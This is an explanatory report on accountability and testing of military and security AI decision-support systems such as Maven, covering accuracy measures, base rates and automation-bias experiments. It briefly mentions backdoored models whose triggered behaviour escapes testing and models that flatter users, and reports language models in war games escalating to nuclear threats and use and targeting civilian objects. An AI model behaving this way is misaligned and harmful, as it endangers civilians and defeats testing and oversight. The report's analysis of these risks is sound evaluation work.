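# Accountability and testing of AI decision-support systems in military and security use

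## What military decision-support systems do and how their errors reach people

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives a person information, a ranking or a recommendation. Armed forces use these systems to find and rank targets and match weapons to them. Police forces and border agencies use them to compare faces against databases or to choose people to search. In each case a person formally makes the decision, which complicates accountability. When a strike hits the wrong building or an officer arrests the wrong man, an investigator has to work out how far the fault lay in the software, its data, the person who accepted the output, or the organisation that set the pace of decisions.

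Decision support dates from the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), and the early systems ran on decision trees that engineers wrote by hand. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a simple program that uses an aircraft's fuel and speed to calculate how far it can fly. Such a program always gives the same answer to the same inputs. In machine learning, developers instead give a program many labelled examples, and the program derives its own rule from them. It labels an object a missile because the object resembles things that people labelled "missile" in the training data. The result is a probability, and often nobody can explain in detail how the program arrived at it.

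Some systems only describe what is there, while others predict or recommend what to do. A program can report that a vehicle is an armoured fighting vehicle, or it can report an 85 per cent likelihood that the vehicle is an enemy tank and advise long-range artillery. Both examples come from *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a 2024 report by Arthur Holland Michel that the International Committee of the Red Cross commissioned and published with its own observations. Advice rests on more built-in assumptions than description does, and those assumptions are harder for users to see. Nadibaidze and her co-authors are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software helps, and they point to many cases where the software seems to weaken the person's role.

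### Who makes the final choice

A decision-support system gives its output to a person, whereas an autonomous weapon, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets with no further human action. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a soldier will attack the civilian unless something stops it, but the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) draw this distinction in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, and they also show its limits. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, can fall into either category because it has a manual mode in which an operator decides whether to fire and an "auto-fire" mode in which the system engages on its own.

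The distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons also disappears when the reviewer approves whatever the system recommends. Blanchard and Bruun regard a decision-support system used this way as effectively an autonomous weapon. The distinction still matters in practice because the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

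### The targeting cycle and the Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System is the US military's data-fusion and targeting software. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to bring AI to intelligence work. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, has been the main industry partner since. A Pentagon official put the number of users at over 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). All US combatant commands use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). In October, the Marine Corps opened it to every unit, including reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

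The targeting cycle runs from setting objectives and finding targets to approving, striking and assessing them. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published military doctrines into four phases, which in practice overlap and loop back.

The cycle starts with setting the campaign's goals. Blanchard and Bruun judge the use of software at this stage to be more an aspiration than a reality so far, though computer wargames may shape the goals indirectly.

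Next, staff find and list targets, a phase in which Maven does a great deal. The fullest public description of the system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Computer-vision models search the imagery and mark each possible target with a yellow box. Analysts are supposed to check the label. Operators then approve or reject each nominated target and rank the approved ones by priority. Other systems also nominate people, flagging those whose habits correlate with those of existing suspects. The reports about Israel's Lavender and Gospel concern this target-finding phase.

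In the third phase, forces carry out the mission. A user picks a detected target, and Maven proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, showing time to strike, distance and fuel. The user selects one and orders the strike from the same interface. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said this used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

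Assessment comes last. The user watches the effects through the same sensor feeds, and software can help to estimate the damage.

Since labels, orders and results all pass through one program, Maven could hold a full record of who approved what, but it is unclear how much of this it records. CSIS describes analysts validating labels and users ordering strikes, but does not mention a log of which evidence a reviewer opened or how long the check took. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want Pentagon policy to require logs that an auditor could follow.

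Officials talk mostly about how much these systems produce. According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. In an exercise series in 2023 and 2024, the US 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the best-regarded targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. These figures measure output and staffing, not how many of the targets were nominated by the software or how many were correctly labeled.

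### What language models do in Maven

Large language models are programs that have been trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions and write prose. In Maven they run through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would use the platform to bring Anthropic's model, Claude, to classified networks. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists tools for analysing uploaded documents, building assistants and writing small functions without code. A former technology chief of the Maven programme told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the image software.

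There is some second-hand evidence of what language models did in the war. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a Polish broadcaster's report of BBC interviews with unnamed insiders, describes satellite and drone data being passed to Claude and other language models, which helped identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. None of these accounts gives the share of targets first identified by a language model, or shows whether analysts checked the raw imagery before relying on the model's summary.

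The models have also changed. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for "any lawful use" and kept its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In February 2026 the defence secretary gave the department six months to remove Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported the late stage of that move, and the Pentagon has since confirmed that it is complete. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that models from xAI, OpenAI and Google have replaced Claude, along with models that customers can host themselves, such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Clubic, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Sankar, who sells the product, describes the change as painless. But Maven with a new model is partly a new system, so earlier test results for its language functions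 do not simply carry over.

### How an error travels

In a hypothetical case, an analyst marked a warehouse as an arms depot three years ago. The owners have since rented it to a food wholesaler, but nobody has updated the entry.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that outdated or corrupt data can feed directly into decisions on the use of force, even when a person remains formally in control. Data can also mislead because of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to build and test a system and the conditions in which it operates. An opponent will try to widen that difference with disguise and decoys, or by feeding false signals to the sensors.

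The image software then misclassifies the warehouse as a military depot because it detects trucks backing up to a loading bay, which they would do whether they carried shells or flour. The new detection seems to confirm the old entry, so an analyst might count two pieces of evidence when there is only an outdated label and an ambiguous picture. People can also be misclassified by resemblance, and the ICRC mentions police officers who carry weapons legitimately.

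The interface can make this worse by leaving out the uncertainty. Holland Michel describes systems that merge several analyses, each of which once involved a person, into a single output, so that an early mistake carries through every later function. If the output is right only when three successive steps are all right, and each step is right 90 per cent of the time with independent errors, the output is right about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A reviewer who sees only the last step's 90 per cent will trust the output too much.

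Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, is a known hazard for reviewers, and it is stronger when the output fits what they already expect. Reviewers are also short of time. Sankar says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Taken literally, and assuming a 40-hour week, that is a drop from four working hours per strike to about 14 seconds. This is a vendor's estimate, and it may leave out the checking of targets and the legal review. But if reviewers work at anything near that speed, they cannot find out who is renting a warehouse. Sankar made the remark in an interview that also covered the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in which Maven's role is disputed.

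The commander approves, and the strike destroys the building. Sensors show a collapsed warehouse at the right coordinates, and the strike appears successful because damage assessment mainly checks whether the weapon had its intended effect. Unless someone learns that the dead were wholesale workers and tells whoever keeps the database, the entry and others like it will still be treated as correct. The entry may even become a training example for the next version of the software.

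### Two kinds of mistake, and who bears them

The warehouse is a false positive, an object wrongly flagged as a threat. False positives mostly harm civilians, but also friendly troops mistaken for the enemy. A missed threat, such as an undetected rocket launcher, mostly harms one's own personnel, because the launcher survives and fires.

A detector that outputs a probability needs a threshold above which it flags an object. Lowering the threshold catches more launchers but also wrongly flags more warehouses. Whoever sets it is therefore trading danger to their own side against danger to people in or near those warehouses, and there is understandable pressure to lower it. With software that counts civilians near a target, however, missed detections endanger the civilians, because the estimate of expected harm comes out too low.

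In police work a false match can put an innocent person in a cell, while a miss leaves a suspect at large.

### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs these choices in war. Under the duty of distinction, attackers must distinguish civilians and civilian objects from military targets and attack only military targets. Under the duty of precaution, they must do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Outside armed conflict, human rights law and domestic law govern police and border agencies instead.

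The ICRC holds that people must make these judgements and cannot pass them to a program, though they may use software to inform themselves. Commanders must assess the information available from all sources. The ICRC thinks that relying on one system's output alone is unlikely to be enough to decide that an object is a lawful target.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch a case in which software informs a proportionality judgement. A target is about to move, and the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already overhead. The system proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and updates its estimate of civilian damage. An officer, a commander and a military lawyer then have to weigh the chance of losing the target against the greater harm. The software cannot judge for them whether that harm is excessive, and if its estimate is wrong, even a careful judgement will rest on the wrong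 figure.

### The case for and the case against

Supporters argue that militaries collect more data than people can review. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drone footage went entirely unwatched, and analysts cannot notice signs of civilians in footage they never watch. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Supporters also point out that software does not tire and applies the same rule to every image. If it gives commanders more of the relevant facts, they should order fewer mistaken strikes. Some writers add that it could improve estimates of civilian harm by mapping critical infrastructure.

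The argument is serious, but there is little public evidence for its last step. CSIS asserts that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its supporting figures cover only speed and staff numbers.

Critics answer that the software shapes the decision before a person gets involved, because it determines which targets appear and in what order. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that people who defer to it for long enough may lose the skill to check it. They also list technical faults, including hidden behaviour planted in a model through tampering and a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Experimenters have observed these faults in advanced AI models, but according to the memo it is plausible, not shown, that they would appear in a targeting system. Wood and colleagues object to treating the systems as one group. A complaint about a face-matching tool may not apply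 to a program that combines radar tracks, so each needs its own evidence.

Much of the disagreement is about how armies would use the time saved. If an army strikes as often as before and spends the extra hours on verification, the supporters are probably right. But it could also use those hours to carry out more strikes. If the software halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong target while the number of strikes rose tenfold, five times as many strikes would hit the wrong target. Slowing down is a recognised way to protect civilians, which US Army guidance from 2016 on preventing civilian casualties calls "tactical patience".

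## Technical tests and what accuracy figures show

Supporters and critics disagree partly about how often the software is wrong, which testers can measure. The basic method is to compare its answers with answers that people have already checked. Developers set aside images that the model never saw in training, analysts label what each image shows, and the model then labels the same images. Because the analysts' labels are treated as correct, a model that repeats an analyst's mistake, such as taking a grain store for an arms depot, is scored as right.

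The comparison gives two main figures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, such as the share of buildings marked as depots that really were depots. Recall is the share of true cases found, such as the share of depots in the images that the model marked. A model that marks only the most obvious depot in a city has perfect precision but misses nearly all the others, while a model that marks every building finds every depot but is useless. Press reports usually give a single "accuracy" figure, which could mean precision, recall, or the share of all cases that the model got right.

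Testers can also check calibration, or whether the system's stated confidence matches its results. Of the cases it rated at 90 per cent confidence, for example, about 90 per cent should be right. An experimental US Air Force targeting program was badly miscalibrated in 2021. According to Military Times, it was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the result, attributed it to the wrong training data.

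These are all tests of the model alone. In an operational test, real users work with the system under realistic conditions, and testers score the decisions that people and software reach together. The joint score can be higher than the model's own if users catch its mistakes, or lower if its output leads them to abandon correct judgements. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that tests should include realistic time pressure and check whether operators can interrupt the system, Military Times reported. Soldiers used Maven in the 18th Airborne Corps exercises, but the published results do not include the number of wrong targets. Congress has since ordered the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models.

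### Why a high score can go with many wrong flags

In a hypothetical example, an army runs a system over the records of 500,000 men, 30,000 of whom are fighters. The system finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else.

| | Fighters | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27,000 | 23,500 | 50,500 |
| Not flagged | 3,000 | 446,500 | 449,500 |
| Total | 30,000 | 470,000 | 500,000 |

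Precision is 27,000 out of 50,500, or about 53 per cent, so nearly half the men on the list are there by mistake. Yet the system sorted 473,500 of the 500,000 men correctly, and its maker could truthfully advertise 94.7 per cent accuracy. (A program that flagged nobody would score 94 per cent.)

The cause is the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is in the population searched. Only 6 per cent of these men are fighters, so wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the others produces almost as many flags as correctly flagging 90 per cent of the fighters. If the army moves the same system to a region where only 6,000 of 500,000 men are fighters, it will flag 5,400 of them along with 24,700 others. Precision falls to about 18 per cent although the software is unchanged. Any confidence figure that the developers calibrated in the first region will also be too high. To reach 90 per cent precision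 in the first region while still finding 27,000 fighters, they would have to cut the share of non-fighters wrongly flagged from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

An "error rate" therefore means little until someone defines it. In the first region the system is wrong about 5.3 per cent of all the men, 5 per cent of the non-fighters and 47 per cent of the men it flags, and a spokesman could call any of these the error rate. The same applies to the figure that sources gave journalists for Israel's Lavender system, and to scores for police face matching, where officers may search a very large database for one person.

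### How many clean trials are enough

A test with no errors also needs careful reading, because a short run of successes can be luck. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of completing *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually rule out any error rate that would have produced the clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* therefore gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate. When *p* is small, this bound is about 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*.

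If a contractor demonstrated 50 flawless detections, the true error rate could still be as high as 6 per cent. The contractor would need 300 clean trials to support a claim that the error rate is no higher than 1 per cent, and 3,000 to support 0.1 per cent. A single mistake among the 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 per cent. The difference matters at the pace of the 2026 Iran war, where a 1 per cent error rate across 13,000 targets would mean 130 wrong targets, compared with 13 at 0.1 per cent. Viveros Álvarez (2024) similarly argues in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* that even a proven low margin of error would endanger thousands of civilians if the system proposes targets fast enough.

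The trials have to be independent. Three thousand frames from one drone flight over one village are much closer to one trial than to 3,000. The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use, and their results apply only to the version tested, so a retrained model is, strictly speaking, a new and untested model.

The calculation does not work for the planted behaviour that Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of, because that behaviour stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. A tester who does not know the trigger will probably never include it, and without it a clean run of any length is no evidence against the behaviour.

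### Maven's published figures

The figures journalists have quoted for Maven's object recognition come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Military Times reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures do not describe the models in use today.

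The figures were hard to interpret even in 2024, because the 60 per cent could be precision or recall. It is also unclear how much time the human analysts had, which matters because the software is meant to go through footage that nobody has time to watch. A model that finds 60 per cent of the vehicles in such footage is useful for a first sort, but its output would be very weak evidence that a particular vehicle is military.

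Earlier accounts of Project Maven's accuracy conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a press report that the software could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week after combat trials began. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the programme, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. Both could be roughly right if they define accuracy differently. The 80 per cent figure might count only cases in which there was a real object to label, while the lower figure would also include detections where there was nothing.

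The newer figures come from Manson's book (2026). According to another review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. This is a clear example of distribution shift. The algorithms also struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. A model that has learned to identify tanks partly by their turrets may not recognise a tank without one.

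The same review reports that, long after Maven's deployment in Ukraine, the software still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, it would make 4,000 incorrect detections over an area 20 kilometres by 20. Calculating its precision, the share of detections that are correct, also requires the number of correct detections, which would vary by location. On a crowded front line, each square kilometre might contain dozens of real vehicles alongside the ten errors. In a quiet district with one military vehicle per ten square kilometres, only about one detection in a hundred would be right, even if the system found every vehicle and its error rate stayed the same.

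Retraining helps. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview about the book, Manson says that the software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks in the first days of the 2022 invasion. The American team gathered more satellite images, pressed its suppliers to improve the algorithms overnight, and trained the algorithms on the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. The supply of good data limits retraining, since a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and the team cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for Ukraine. A military's models are therefore likely to be least accurate at the start of a war in a new place. Training a model to spot armoured columns also does not make it better at telling a militia's pickup truck from a farmer's.

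In some cases, software has detected people faster than human analysts or found people they missed. American forces were once about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him, but when the Maven team ran the software on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. In a live raid, according to Kraus, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Single cases picked out afterwards cannot establish a rate, but they suggest it would be worth timing how long people and software each take to notice a civilian entering the frame before a strike, using many video clips. If the software were consistently faster, that would be a strong argument for using it as a warning system, regardless of how precisely it identifies targets.

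Manson argues that the public needs concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable or unreliable in order to judge whether the military is moving too fast. She says it would also help to know when commanders decided not to rely on one.

### Language models on military advice

Language models are harder to score because a question such as whether to escalate a crisis has no agreed answer. Researchers have mostly measured what models tend to recommend and how much the recommendation changes when it should not. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations in a war game, and most of the models escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues found that same year that models in a US–China war game could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Developers have since replaced those models.

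*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the data company Scale AI, is the newest and largest test. International-relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 on nuclear escalation and 25 each on arms control, proliferation and non-proliferation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, such as one saying that the state's survival was at stake. They put each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to eight models five times, with the answer options in random order, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to pick one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

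The models chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of escalation responses. Threats were much more common, and the share of responses with a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Averaged over the models, that share was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, and some of the models' explanations referred to China's policy of no first use. The added sentences had a smaller effect, raising the rate by at most 8 percentage points.

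The models' inconsistency is more troubling for decision support. All five runs of a model agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts overall, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of these prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer who asked twice could have received one of each. The tests used a temperature of 1, a setting that lets answers vary, and a lower temperature would probably have produced more agreement. More agreement would not have made the advice better, as Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often.

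Jensen and colleagues acknowledge limits in their design. They did not put the scenarios to human experts, so nobody can say whether a rate of 8 or 23 per cent is high. The fixed list of answers also excludes advice an adviser might well give. When the researchers reran a sample with "none of the above" added, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses and 14 of 24 arms control responses. In the arms control cases, every alternative the models offered was some form of conditional cooperation.

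Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had models act as leaders instead of advisers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as heads of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. Actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and a random "accident" occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one.

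Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. In 329 turns no model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold 17 per cent of the time and won none, while in games with a deadline it always crossed the threshold and won 75 per cent. Payne cautions that because the deadlines were part of the scenarios, he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the story. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars happened because the accident rule pushed already extreme choices to the maximum, while Gemini chose one deliberately.

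Claude never reached all-out war in the tournament, but each model filled only 14 seats, counting both sides when it played itself. Zero cases in 14 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 20 per cent, so an assurance about a model's restraint would need far more games.

Payne's rates of nuclear use are much higher than those of Jensen and colleagues, partly because of how use is counted. A game lasts many turns, and a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use per turn would add up to about 26 per cent over 15 turns. That is still far below Payne's 64 to 86 per cent, so much of the remaining gap must come from the set-up and from differences between the models. Payne's models had to win against an opponent who was also escalating. A model's score on calm single questions is therefore a poor guide to how it would behave in a running crisis, though Payne's figures are an equally poor forecast of the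 advice an officer would get from an AI staff assistant.

The most specific figures on targeting law are in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 through 90 simulated conflicts in three regions of the world. Its measures included how often the models targeted civilian objects, how often they targeted objects with both civilian and military uses, and how many simulated civilian casualties they accepted. All three models targeted civilian objects, in breach of the principle of distinction, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Each combination of model and region had few runs, so the ranking of the models is less certain than the finding that all three breached the principle. These were off-the-shelf models without the instructions or legal checks that a military might add. Outside researchers may also be constrained in running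 such tests, because, as *WARBENCH* (2026) acknowledges, putting military scenarios to commercial models may conflict with the providers' terms on violent content.

None of these tests closely resembles what language models are known to do in Maven, which is mostly to process documents and help prepare reports. A more relevant test would give the model a file of intelligence on a proposed target, in which one report mentions a clinic next door, and count how often the model's summary leaves the clinic out. Jensen and colleagues similarly say that any fielded system, with its own instructions, documents and tools, needs its own independent evaluation.

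### What a test of the model leaves out

None of the tests described so far would catch the out-of-date database entry in the warehouse example. A test of the image software checks whether it recognises a large building with trucks outside, which it does. A test of the language model checks whether it summarises the file faithfully, but a faithful summary of a wrong entry repeats the error. Each component could score 100 per cent and the recommendation could still be wrong. People briefed on the preliminary findings about the Minab school strike told CNN that US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence, and if so, a better object-recognition score would not have helped.

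The data needs separate testing. Auditors could draw entries at random, check each against recent imagery and other sources, and report the share that is out of date. As with clean trials, finding no errors in 300 randomly chosen entries would support a claim that fewer than 1 per cent are wrong. Auditors should probably sample more heavily near homes, schools and hospitals, where a mistake would do the most harm.

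A test can also become irrelevant when users find a new purpose for the system. Maven began as a video-analysis tool, but operators turned it into a targeting tool. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) calls this shift "intention creep". A detector good enough to tell an analyst where to look first may not be good enough to support a strike. Assaad and Dorsey also consider it almost impossible to build a dataset that captures every aspect of a battlefield, and they doubt that simulation can fill the gap.

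Camouflage and decoys also make any wartime accuracy score less reliable. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He was describing drones at the front, and he thinks the technology works much better against large offensives in the open. An average score for a past month of fighting combines both situations, and it becomes outdated once the other side learns what the software looks for. Decoys increase the number of false identifications, and a destroyed decoy can be mistaken for a success.

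Last, the correct answers are often unknown in war. To measure precision, someone has to find out what each flagged object was, which may mean reaching a site in enemy territory. To measure recall, someone would have to know about all the launchers that the software missed, and analysts may learn of a missed launcher only when it fires, if at all. A military might be tempted to treat its operators' approvals as the correct answers instead. Kraus quotes an officer who agreed with the algorithm's conclusions in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." Counting approvals like these as correct would raise the score whenever reviewers stopped checking.

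An independent team could gather better evidence by checking at least a random sample of strikes and rejected recommendations against later imagery, captured documents and nearby residents' accounts. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told the September hearing that the Pentagon should run such reviews after operations. He also asked to what extent it was verifying target accuracy across its thousands of strikes.

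## Experiments on people who review machine recommendations

An army that treats its operators' approvals as correct answers assumes that the operators catch the software's mistakes. Controlled experiments can test that assumption because the researchers write the advice and know which of it is wrong.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the most direct test so far on future officers. In May 2025 they invited all 529 students on a compulsory course at West Point, the US Army's academy, to take a survey, and 236 took part. They compared these cadets with 702 young people who had attended university, from a 2022 survey that Kahn and Horowitz ran in nine countries, including the United States.

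All respondents judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by checking its wing taper, wing tips and tail against a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds an adviser then offered an opinion, and respondents could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

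Switching to the algorithm's wrong advice counted as automation bias, and failing to take its correct advice counted as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is the better guide. Both measures cover only the five easier rounds, in which respondents could check the advice against the picture.

Cadets switched to wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9 per cent. Those figures include the rounds in which the algorithm was right. In the rounds with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. The cadets made only 20 such switches, so their true rate could plausibly be from 4 to 12 per cent, but the gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

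Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public hardly reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust. In the experiment, however, the description did not indicate accuracy, since the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. The same habit could lead an officer to believe a contractor who describes a poor system as well tested.

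The authors think that military and AI education probably explains the cadets' lead, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets differed from the public in many other ways. They knew more about AI, and 59 per cent had a scientific or technical education, against 36 per cent of the public. They answered three years later, when AI was more familiar. They were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right. The public got 52 per cent right, about what they would get by guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend an answer. The statistical adjustment includes the practice score, but five practice rounds measure skill only crudely.

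### The problem with the aversion figure

The study's other main result is that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, but I would not rely on these numbers.

The advice was right in only about half the rounds, so rejecting right advice in 45 per cent of all rounds would mean rejecting it around 90 per cent of the times it was given. People are unlikely to have turned down that many good corrections, and the scoring is a likelier explanation. Respondents counted as following advice only if they switched to it, so a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the algorithm and kept it seems to have been counted as rejecting right advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence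 in one's first answer.

The same scoring affects the automation-bias figure. If a respondent and the algorithm made the same mistake, the respondent had no reason to switch, so the round did not count as bias. In a real strike cell, that shared mistake would go through. A better measure would use only the rounds in which a respondent first answered correctly and then received wrong advice. If people did as well in the experiment as in the practice rounds, the public switched to the wrong answer in roughly a third of those cases and the cadets in about one in nine. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that the cadets' advantage is real and that the public is more prone to automation bias than the 9 per cent figure implies.

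### When people give way

The task came from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), the original survey of 9,000 adults. Its main finding was that people with the least knowledge of and exposure to AI switched their answer after an algorithm's advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a middling background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. Because the survey compared different people, it does not show how taking a course would affect any one person.

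Self-confidence also affected how often respondents switched. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on an algorithm's advice over 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. Respondents switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment does not show how much of the increase came from time pressure.

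Both studies expressed confidence as a sentence about how much testing the adviser had undergone, and neither showed a percentage. Military software does report percentages, and because the Air Force's program was badly miscalibrated, their effect on reviewers needs its own test. In the 2023 survey, people who trusted AI relied heavily on the testing claim, while people who distrusted AI paid little attention to it. A misleading confidence figure would therefore probably do the most damage among reviewers who already trust the software.

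People deferred to the machine much more often in experiments where they could not check its recommendations. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images in quick succession, each for about two-thirds of a second and with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory whether it was enemy or civilian, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot told participants it could make mistakes, and its opinions were random.

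When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment, with 135 people, and 67 per cent of the time in the second, with 423. Accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. Participants reversed their decision on whether to kill about as often. Making the robot humanlike made little difference, since participants still reversed their identification 65 per cent of the time when a plain machine disagreed by text box. Those who kept their identification had been more confident from the start, at about 66 on a scale of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

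These rates are far above the West Point ones, partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements. The tasks also differed in a way that matters for targeting. Anyone who looked could see the aircraft's tail on the screen, but participants had to recall the missing symbol from memory. An analyst with fresh imagery and a second source is closer to the first situation, while one who sees a name, a score and an approval button is closer to the second and should probably expect to agree with the machine.

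One encouraging result was that participants in both experiments were less likely to reverse their decision when they had first identified the people as civilians than when they had identified them as enemies. The researchers interpreted this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. Many participants still changed "civilian" to "enemy" after a recommendation that was generated at random.

### Experiments with military personnel

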